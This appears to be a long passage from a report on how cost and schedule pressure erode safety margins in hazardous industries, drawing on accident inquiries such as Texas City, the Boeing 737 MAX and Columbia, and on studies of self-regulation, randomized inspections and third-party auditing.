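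Researchers therefore count smaller, more frequent events that may lead to a serious accident. They usually count unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that a scram puts extreme stress on a plant's equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. A scram is also hard to hide, because the reactor stops producing power.

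Other counts depend more on what a plant chooses to report. In France, according to Bizet (2017), the managers who run power plants also declare their safety events to the authorities.

A proxy such as the number of emergency shutdowns can also mislead when every event it counts is real. The yearly risk of a core melt is roughly *f* × *q*, where *f* is the number of emergency shutdowns a year and *q* is the chance that the backup systems fail after one. If a plant has one shutdown every three years and *q* is 3 in 10,000, the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a new owner improves the main pumps, which are used every day to generate power, but neglects the backup pumps because they bring in no revenue. If shutdowns fall by 20 percent and *q* rises by half, the risk of a melt becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was, even though the proxy has improved by 20 percent.

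This case is invented, and the NRC requires plants to test their backup equipment partly to prevent such cases. But it shows why better data on shutdowns would not remove the doubt about proxies. The events that researchers can count tend to be those that interrupt production, which a profit-seeking owner already wants to avoid.

### Two reviews of several industries

The most systematic review of transport is Elvik (2006), *Economic deregulation and transport safety*, which combined estimates from 25 studies. Eleven concerned roads, ten aviation, two railways, and two travelers switching between kinds of transport. Elvik concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety. The railway estimates showed an improvement, but he did not attribute it to deregulation because he had only two studies and neither was an experiment. Those two studies were an early version of Evans's work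 and Savage's study of American railroads, so Elvik's railway result adds no new evidence to theirs.

There is even less evidence for other industries. Egan and colleagues searched for studies of how privatization affected health and safety in any industry in a rich country between 1945 and 2005. Of 13,532 possible studies, 11 met their standards. They found no robust evidence that privatization increased injuries, but the strongest study found more stress-related illness among workers after a privatization that cut jobs.

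Before most of the American reactor sales had taken effect, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the risk analyst Vicki Bier and her colleagues what to expect. Their 2001 report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, covered American airlines, American railroads and the British nuclear industry. It drew on published studies and interviews with managers, union representatives and safety regulators, so it shows how trouble developed better than accident counts do.

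Bier and her colleagues found that deregulation was compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety measures also helped production. American railroads raised their annual spending on track fivefold while halving their workforce, and derailments from bad track declined. But federal investigators named fatigue and understaffing as contributing factors in major railroad accidents. Airlines and railroads also had safety problems after mergers.

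The British nuclear industry had the same problem as Railtrack after privatization. It cut staff heavily, gave more work to contractors, and lost people who knew the plants' history. Nuclear inspectors noticed and made companies show in advance that a major reorganization would not harm safety, whereas on the railway the loss of knowledge became obvious only after a rail broke.

The report also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the good records. Large subsidies protected British nuclear companies in the first years after privatization, and without them the job cuts might have been deeper. Bier told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that one serious accident in any part of the nuclear industry would be disastrous for all of it. So even though the new owners now competed in the same wholesale markets, they still had a reason to care how their rivals ran their reactors.

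### Competition with the inspectors still there

In all these industries, governments gave up ownership or control of prices but kept the safety rules, and most had to spend more on enforcing them. British rail regulators and accident investigators together had about 245 staff in 2006, compared with 30 to 40 in the 1980s. Evans thinks privatization caused most of the increase, because inspectors had many more companies to check and the companies changed more often. British nuclear inspectors hired some extra staff before privatization, whereas the FAA had to catch up after airline deregulation.

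The studies therefore compare protected industries with competitive ones, but both had safety regulators, and those in the competitive industries were often stronger. They suggest that an industry can lose its protection from competition without an obvious rise in accidents if an outside regulator can inspect its work and stop it. None of the studies covers a hazardous industry that faced competition without such a regulator.

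Hausman warned that her result might no longer hold if safety rules were loosened. The changes President Trump ordered at the NRC in 2025 may test this. If they weaken inspections, backup equipment could deteriorate for years while emergency shutdowns stay rare, because owners will still lose money whenever a reactor stops.

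## Accident inquiries: how cost and schedule pressure used up safety margins

After a disaster, investigators can read budgets, emails and maintenance records that outsiders never saw, and sometimes work out year by year what managers cut and who objected. Inquiries into five sets of accidents help show whether protection from competition keeps safety margins intact. Two involved BP and Boeing, which had commercial rivals, and the other three involved NASA, the US Navy and the FAA, public bodies that had none.

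### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed into an old disposal drum, and the liquid shot out of the drum's open stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people in and around temporary trailers, injured 180, and cost more than $1.5 billion.

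The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't fine anyone. Its staff interviewed 370 people and traced the refinery's spending back to the early 1990s, when Amoco owned it. Capital spending fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. BP merged with Amoco and in 1999 told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. Texas City's managers planned to cut faster than other refiners, and they measured their performance with data from Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries on cost, staffing and reliability. Solomon didn't measure how well a refinery prevented explosions, so spending on prevention could only make Texas City look worse.

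The refinery cut fire drills, safety meetings, inspectors and training courses. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007) reports that managers cut the area's control board operators from two to one, then gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP review in 2003 recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never provided one. By the day of the explosion, the unit's operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In Rasmussen's drift model, cost and workload push an organization toward danger separately, but here the cost cuts also increased the workload.

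Liquid had also risen too high in almost every startup since 2000, partly because operators had gotten into the habit of controlling the drain valve by hand to protect a furnace. BP investigated none of these startups.

BP's staff and consultants warned the company every year from 2002. That year a new director found the equipment "in complete decline", and a follow-up study blamed ten years of lower maintenance spending. In October the vice president for refining told managers that their finances were in "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded stopped new training courses. Engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but the company chose a cheaper option. CSB concluded that a flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. In 2004 a survey found that workers had an exceptional fear of a catastrophe.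 The same year executives challenged the refineries to cut spending by another 25 percent.

OSHA, the workplace regulator, had made one planned inspection of the Texas City refinery's defenses against major accidents, in 1998. From 1995 to 2005 it inspected only about one in 500 such plants this way each year, while British inspectors visited each of theirs every five years. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement. It collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery over the twenty years before the explosion, while the refinery saved $33 million in 1999 alone by cutting capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance.

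BP and OSHA also both judged safety by the rate of personal injuries, which was low at the refinery. These injuries mostly come from falls, vehicles and similar causes, so the rate is a poor measure of explosion risk. BP's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent, and measured safety only by the injury rate. OSHA chose which sites to inspect largely by injury rates, so the refinery got less attention than its condition deserved.

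### Boeing and Airbus

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 jet with engines that burned less fuel. In July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

The bigger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by itself. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and it promoted the 737 MAX as a plane that 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training, which saved airlines money. Bad sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

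On the 737 MAX, Boeing gave up the safety margin provided by a cross-check between two sensors and by pilots knowing what the software could do. Neither safeguard would have made the plane more attractive to airlines, and extra training would have made it less attractive.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which staff of the Democratic majority wrote after an 18-month investigation. They blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and a "culture of concealment" that kept information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. The committee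 found that Boeing dismissed such concerns from employees or handled them inadequately, according to AirInsight (2020).

The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were supposed to exercise judgment on the regulator's behalf, but Boeing paid them and wanted the plane approved on time. The FAA therefore depended on Boeing for both the facts and much of the judgment about them. The agency also acted slowly when it had its own evidence. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

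Regulators then grounded the MAX for 20 months. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX at 14,830 feet, but nobody died. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols in 737 Max* (2025) reports that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, never found out who reinstalled the panel.

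NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* blames Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers. Boeing had voluntarily adopted a safety management system, a documented process for finding and controlling hazards, but the FAA did not formally oversee it and NTSB judged it inadequate. The FAA had also failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with how workers removed parts. The earlier MAX crashes had drawn attention mostly to software and certification, and examining those would not have revealed the door plug's missing bolts. After the blowout, the FAA barred Boeing from raising MAX output until quality improved. This reduced the reward for haste, which fines and training requirements do not do.

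### Columbia

NASA had no competitor that could take over the space shuttle's work, but its shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40 percent in the 1990s, according to Warwick in *Flight International*. The White House and Congress expected NASA to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers distributed a screensaver that counted down the days.

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers rejected the request. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. On February 1 hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

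Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) reports that Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, complained that parts of NASA denied there had been schedule pressure while others insisted there had been. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, because the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster had criticized the old one for lacking money, staff and independence. Instead, it found that much the same weaknesses had returned. The board recommended that an independent engineering authority decide on technical requirements and exceptions to them. One member, Stephen Turcotte, said the shuttle program "should not be deciding its own margins".

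The *Columbia* accident shows where pressure can come from when there is no market. It is not an example of a highly reliable organization in decline, because the Berkeley group never counted NASA as an HRO. NASA fell short of Rochlin's criteria, since it did not lose permission to operate after a disaster and resumed shuttle flights less than three years after losing *Challenger*. With the loss of *Columbia*, the program had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in every 57.

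### Two collisions at sea

The Navy, which ran the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group admired, had two fatal collisions in 2017. In June its destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors, and in August the USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. The crews had made basic errors in navigation and lookout. According to MarineLink, sailors at the controls of the *McCain* did not know the steering system well enough.

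The destroyers based in Japan were short of the training time that serves as slack on a carrier. Commanders kept sending them on urgent missions at short notice, and ships stationed abroad have fewer chances for training and repair than ships based in the United States. In 2015, 7 percent of the combat certifications required for the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers and their crews had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier, Federal News Network reported. At a Senate hearing, a member cited press reports that the *Fitzgerald*'s certifications had lapsed in all ten key areas and the *McCain*'s in six (*Senate Hearing 115-733*).

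The Navy's own inquiry, the *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), also blamed the budget limits that Congress set in 2011, which made it harder to crew the ships fully. But much of the blame went to commanders of the western Pacific fleet, who did not recognize that they had a problem, according to Professional Mariner's *Navy review finds weakness in surface fleet manning, training*.

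Congress's auditors had warned about ships based abroad but could only advise. The certifications measured the lost safety margin quite well, but no regulator could keep a ship in port when its certifications expired. The commanders who decided whether a ship was ready also needed it at sea.

### The collision over the Potomac

The January 2025 collision near Washington is the hardest of the five to reconcile with the theory of outside supports, because air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's original cases. Leveson and colleagues credited its good record to the wide spacing between aircraft, but over the Potomac River that spacing had almost disappeared. A helicopter at the 200-foot ceiling of Route 4, near the eastern shore, could pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach to runway 33. FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*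 (2026) lists errors in the Army helicopters' altimeters among the causes, and these errors could remove much of the remaining separation.

On the evening of the accident, the airliner was approaching runway 1 when the tower asked its pilots to use runway 33 instead. One controller in the Washington tower was doing two jobs, handling both the airliners and the helicopters, according to NTSB (2026) testimony to the Senate. The radar rooms of the 1980s, by contrast, had spare controllers to watch over a busy colleague.

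After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, a working group recommended that the FAA move or remove Route 4, and the FAA did neither (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*). The NTSB named the route's placement as a probable cause of the collision. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also faults the Army's risk management.

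The pressure came from several groups that wanted to use the same small area of airspace. Airlines wanted flights to the airport nearest the Capitol, members of Congress wanted direct flights home, and the Army wanted its route along the river. In 2024 Congress added five daily round trips over the objections of senators from Virginia and Maryland. So few flights are very unlikely to have caused the collision, but they show that Congress was pushing for more traffic at the airport.

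### Pressure without competitors

These cases show that an organization without market rivals can still have reasons to cut safety, which rules out the simplest version of the argument for insulation. NASA was under pressure from its budget and the space station deadline, the Navy from its missions, and the FAA from a crowded airport. The Navy did have military rivals, since China and North Korea were part of the reason its ships were in such demand. Public funding protects slack only if the people who control the budget want to keep that slack.

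Competition still creates a difficulty that the public bodies did not have. If Boeing had spent two more years on the MAX, airlines could have bought more planes from Airbus, and Boeing's managers could not have stopped them. Congress could have given NASA another year for the space station, and the FAA could have closed Route 4 with a short notice, as it did after the collision. Pressure in a public body comes from decisions that identifiable people can reverse, though in these three cases nobody did so in time.

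In all the cases, regardless of who owned the organization, the people who decided how much safety margin was enough were also responsible for output. This was true of refinery managers, the shuttle program and the fleet's commanders. Boeing employees approved their own company's design, and the FAA regulated the same air traffic it had to keep moving. The warnings mostly came from people who could not stop the work, such as engineers, auditors and a working group. OSHA and the FAA had the power to stop BP and Boeing, but OSHA almost never checked and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing.

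One exception at BP shows that managers under the same pressure had some choice. When the company ordered the 25 percent cut in 1999, the leader of one refinery considered it unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

### How far to trust an inquiry

Accident investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. He asked how likely each outcome would have seemed from the account alone. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had heard, even when it was false. An investigator reading NASA's emails about foam knows which ones matter, but the managers who received them also had messages about hundreds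 of problems that never destroyed a shuttle.

Documents written before the accident reduce this problem but do not remove it. Texas City's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the refinery "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". This required no special foresight, because 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, or about 0.77 a year. If the deaths were independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months was 1 − e^(−1.15), or about 68 percent. Some of those workers probably died in the same accident, so the true chance was lower. The 2002 study, which linked frequent leaks and poor maintenance to the danger of a major accident, is much better evidence that BP had a specific warning.

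A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that investigators find heavy cost or schedule pressure behind all five of five accidents. If 80 percent of similar organizations are under heavy pressure, this would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33) even if pressure had no effect on accidents. If only 30 percent are, it would happen about once in 400 times. Inquiries don't supply this percentage because they investigate only organizations that had accidents. The calculation also assumes that the accidents were chosen without regard to pressure, but accidents become famous examples of production pressure because investigators found it.

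The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up at CSB's urging under former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's refineries in the United States. It found an open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point in Washington State but a lack of trust at Texas City and two others, although all five had the same owner and faced the same demands from London. The panel also found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice, yet only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. These findings suggest that pressure makes an accident more likely but not certain, though five refineries are too few to show how much more likely.

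Inquiries into the same accident can also disagree about its causes. The CSB made cost-cutting central to its explanation of the explosion. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that BP disputed this and that its own investigators did not list budget decisions as root causes. The Baker panel, which was not charged with finding the cause of the explosion, said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

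Part of this dispute is about intent, which budgets cannot settle, and part depends on which failure one examines. The missing second operator can be traced to the 1999 cuts with some confidence, but the faulty level gauge cannot, because its settings came from a data sheet that probably dated from 1975.

Agreement between inquiries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators learn from one another. CSB deliberately copied the *Columbia* board's method of looking for organizational causes as well as technical ones. Two members of the Baker panel, Leveson and the psychologist Douglas Wiegmann, had worked on *Columbia* or advised NASA on safety. The method can reveal causes that an investigator who stops at the operator's mistake would miss, such as the staffing cut that left the operator alone at the control board, but investigators who look for organizational causes will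 usually find some.

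## Evaluations of self-regulation and legally required safety management

The staff who warned BP about Texas City, and the Boeing engineer who asked about the single sensor, could raise their concerns with managers, but no law required a manager who rejected a warning to tell the regulator. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had already proposed such a requirement in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He had taken part in interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, and he thought that companies could catch their own offenders far better than governments could.

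At one American drug company's plant in Australia, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff dismissed any odd result as a testing error and recorded the drug as full strength, so he slipped weak samples in among the normal ones to see who would report them.

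But a company that can police itself may not want to. Braithwaite thought that a voluntary program would stop violations that cost the company money and many that cost it nothing, while managers would commonly ignore advice that was expensive in the long run. So he proposed to keep the company's inspectors and make it risky to overrule them:

1. Each company writes safety rules for its own operations, which must meet minimum standards set by the legislature.
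2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back, after citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules and recommend discipline.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. The regulator audits the group, makes some inspections of its own, and prosecutes companies that break their rules.

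The duty to report an overruling is the most original part of Braithwaite's proposal. It gives the compliance director a personal reason to speak up, and it makes stopping a violation easier for managers than fighting over it. His example is Kepone, a pesticide that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year. Illegal discharges of it into the James River in Virginia cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and cleanup. The chief executive hadn't known what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have acted if an internal group had told top managers and threatened to report them.

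Braithwaite's plan is also meant to keep compliance reports candid. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required every laboratory that tests drugs to have a quality unit. The industry objected that these units would write bland reports if officials could read them, so the FDA agreed not to ask for their findings routinely. Under the plan, a company could keep its compliance reports private only as long as it followed the compliance group's advice.

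### Rules made to measure

Braithwaite also used an argument from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser to support letting companies write different rules. A stricter universal standard can make an industry less safe, because some firms will find it cheaper to break the rule than to obey it.

In an invented example, ten plants each face a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million for breaking a safety rule, so the expected fine is $100,000. A moderate rule reduces accident risk by 20 percent and costs every plant less than $100,000, so all ten obey. A stricter rule would reduce risk by 30 percent, but it costs six of the plants more than $100,000, so only four obey and the average reduction falls to 12 percent. A regulator who approves rules plant by plant could require 30 percent from those four and 20 percent from the other six, for an average of 24 percent. Doubling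 the chance of detection could raise the average to 30 percent if the stricter rule cost each plant less than $200,000, because all ten would then obey it.

Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982. Airlines proposed the procedures for a new route, such as approach altitudes and survival equipment, and governments approved them. American coal mines wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and breaking an approved plan was an offense. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company was sentenced to sixty days in prison after ignoring an approved plan in a case where a roof fall killed a miner. Local miners had also persuaded the government to withdraw its approval of some plans, which suggests that people may defend a rule more actively when their own safety depends on it.

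Mining also shows how plans can become less tailored to each mine. Officials could approve most plans in a couple of days, and about 90 percent of dust-control plans were agency questionnaires that companies filled in. Braithwaite cites this as evidence that approval is affordable, but it could equally mean that most companies never thought hard about the dust in their own mines.

### Can a company's own inspectors be independent?

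Readers of Braithwaite's drafts doubted this more than any other part of the plan. He replied that drug companies' compliance staff often won arguments against executives, and that their careers depended on finding problems. In some companies only the president could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch of drugs. The president had to do so in writing, and was unlikely to risk his reputation for one batch.

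This is fairly good evidence that an inside group can be tough, but it comes from an industry where bad products led to lawsuits and the FDA was watching. Braithwaite reports that marketing managers pressed hardest to pass a doubtful batch when a major customer threatened to switch to a competitor. He conceded that managers who can't fire a compliance director can still cut travel money or assign poor offices. For these reasons, his plan relies on an outside regulator to audit the group and does not leave some limits to local bargaining. He thought the maximum level of coal dust, for example, should be set nationally, and that a mine that couldn't meet it should close.

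Small firms can't afford an independent inspectorate, so Braithwaite kept direct government inspection for them. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed the plan further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes a revised version of the 1982 article. Their regulator starts with persuasion and, if a company keeps refusing to comply, moves up to warning letters, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of the license. Persuasion is more effective when both sides know these penalties can follow. The resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, who rarely had to do more than hint, had this advantage.

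A company can write its own safety rules under much weaker arrangements, and the differences matter for reading the evidence.

| | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | What the law punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | A trade association or the firm | Nobody outside the industry | Nothing |
| Management-based regulation | The firm | Often nobody | Failing to plan and, under some laws, failing to follow the plan |
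| Enforced self-regulation | The firm | The regulator | Breaking the firm's own approved rules, or hiding that managers overruled the compliance group |

The term in the middle row comes from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Most safety laws specify either the equipment a firm must use or the result it must achieve. A management-based law requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, but leaves the content of the plan to the firm. *Management-Based Regulation* draws its cases from food safety, industrial safety and pollution, and some recent state laws on AI take a similar form. The approach suits industries whose plants differ too much for one technical rule and whose results are hard to measure, as they are for rare disasters. But inspectors have a difficult job, because they must judge whether a firm has managed well when nobody agrees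 exactly what good management is.

The 1992 federal rule that covered the Texas City refinery required BP to analyze hazards, train operators and maintain equipment, but OSHA hardly ever checked whether the company complied.

### A code without penalties

The best-known test of a voluntary code concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry adopted in 1989. Five years earlier a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. To belong to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, each company now had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results, and companies graded their own progress without any required outside check. A member of the association's board called the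 approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the program with other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the program began. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

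Companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than was typical for their size and sector. Dirty companies had the most to learn, so their joining does not show bad faith. But members then improved more slowly than non-members. In the simpler model, the gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 units a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

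Before 1990, future members reduced their emissions about as fast as other companies. After the program began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members but by only about 2 at members. Membership may have protected companies from criticism, which then fell on the others, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the ten years, so any member could truthfully claim progress.

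The study measured pollution, which mostly harms other people. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later examined accidents as well, using data up to 2001 and a statistical correction for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Member companies' plants had roughly 16 percent higher toxic emissions than comparable plants, but roughly 70 percent fewer accidents. The accident estimate depends heavily on the correction, and such a large effect calls for some caution. But the pattern matches the economic models' predictions, since an explosion can destroy the company's own plant.

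King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had few members, little competition among them and the backing of the NRC. They suggest that a self-regulating industry needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what members are doing and penalize them. The association has since changed its program. According to a reply to the research quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security program now included third-party checks. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a summary of the wider research, that effective programs draw on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from nongovernmental organizations. He also reports that a federal document credited his work with Lenox for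 helping to improve Responsible Care.

### Planning by law

When a state makes planning compulsory, it avoids a problem with voluntary programs, which dirty companies can join for the label while clean ones stay out. By the early 1990s, 14 American states had required manufacturers to study how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce them. Most of these laws did not require plants to carry out their plans.

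Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect. It used the same federal database as King and Lenox but covered about 31,000 plants in many industries. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than the others, and were more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source.

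The advantage lasted about six years. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in their first plan, leaving little for later ones, or the yearly planning may have become a formality. States that passed such laws may also have been putting other pressure on polluters. Still, the result is notable because the laws demanded so little. It suggests that many managers had never looked for available savings. It is weaker evidence about precautions that never save money, because a plan showing that such a precaution is expensive gives the plant no reason to adopt it.

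Regulators' actions can also affect whether a company keeps its promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without facing an explicit threat of punishment. The second finding fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion.

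Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep the promise, so self-regulation works best at the plants that need it least. Marcus had found much the same among nuclear plants. Regulators don't choose their targets at random, so the study can't fully separate the effect of regulators' attention from the reasons a plant attracted it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

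These findings come from studies of pollution, where data are plentiful. Coglianese and Nash (2006) observed that relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies existed and that researchers had made little effort to combine their results.

### Inspections drawn by lot

The effect of inspections on accidents is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit a workplace after something has gone wrong there. Accidents tend to fall back to normal after a bad year even without a visit, so comparing a workplace before and after an inspection overstates the effect. Comparing inspected workplaces with ordinary ones understates it, because inspected workplaces are more dangerous to begin with.

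California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries, which made it possible to measure their effect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had picked with 409 matched ones that it could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent in the following years. The average remaining injury therefore cost about 18 percent less, so the inspections must have prevented serious injuries as well as minor ones. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected companies were no more likely to close.

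This is the strongest evidence in the field that an ordinary inspection makes a workplace safer. However, it concerns injuries to individual workers, and a low injury rate does not rule out a major accident. The rate at Texas City was low until the explosion. An inspector can spot a missing guard rail in an afternoon, but a team may need several weeks to find out whether a refinery's staff would notice an overfilled tower.

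Governments often save money by relying on private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor each year and send the report to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and could hire somebody else next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers helped redesign this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

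Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. False reports clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors knew in advance what result they needed. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

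The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and a bonus all at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that the auditors' dishonesty came mainly from who paid them, since the same kind of professionals did honest work under different terms.

Better information helps only if the regulator uses it. In a related experiment, published by Duflo and her co-authors in 2018, Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator seldom imposed costly penalties except on extreme polluters, and its staff already knew where to look for many of those. When an inspector finds a moderate violation and no penalty follows, the factory's manager learns that moderate violations are safe.

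### What a safety management system contains

A safety management system (SMS) requires a firm to document its plan for preventing accidents, including how it finds hazards, controls them, checks that the controls work and corrects what fails. Governments now require such systems in several dangerous industries, but who checks them varies in important ways.

| Industry | What the firm must have | Outside check |
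|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A safety policy with a named responsible executive, hazard and risk analysis, monitoring of whether controls work, and training | The aviation authority accepts the system and inspects it |
| Canadian railways | Safety targets, risk assessments when operations change, accident reporting, training and internal audits | The transport department audits railways |
| British offshore oil | A safety case, which must show that the operator has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable | The regulator must accept the case before the platform may operate |
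| American offshore oil | Hazard analysis, rules for changing equipment, operating procedures, maintenance, training and emergency plans | An accredited outside auditor, whom the operator chooses |

The aviation requirements follow a common international standard. The FAA required airlines to have safety management systems by 2018 and extended the rule to aircraft makers in 2024, after Boeing's voluntary system did not prevent the door-plug accident.

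The British offshore system comes closest to Braithwaite's plan. It was adopted after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The platform used written permits to stop one crew from starting equipment that another was repairing, but crews had long treated the permits casually, and on the night of the fire they started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing. Under the new rules, an operator writes its own safety case and commits an offense if it doesn't follow the procedures in it. The United States began requiring offshore operators to have safety management systems in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The auditors of these systems must be accredited, but the operator still hires them, as factories did in Gujarat.

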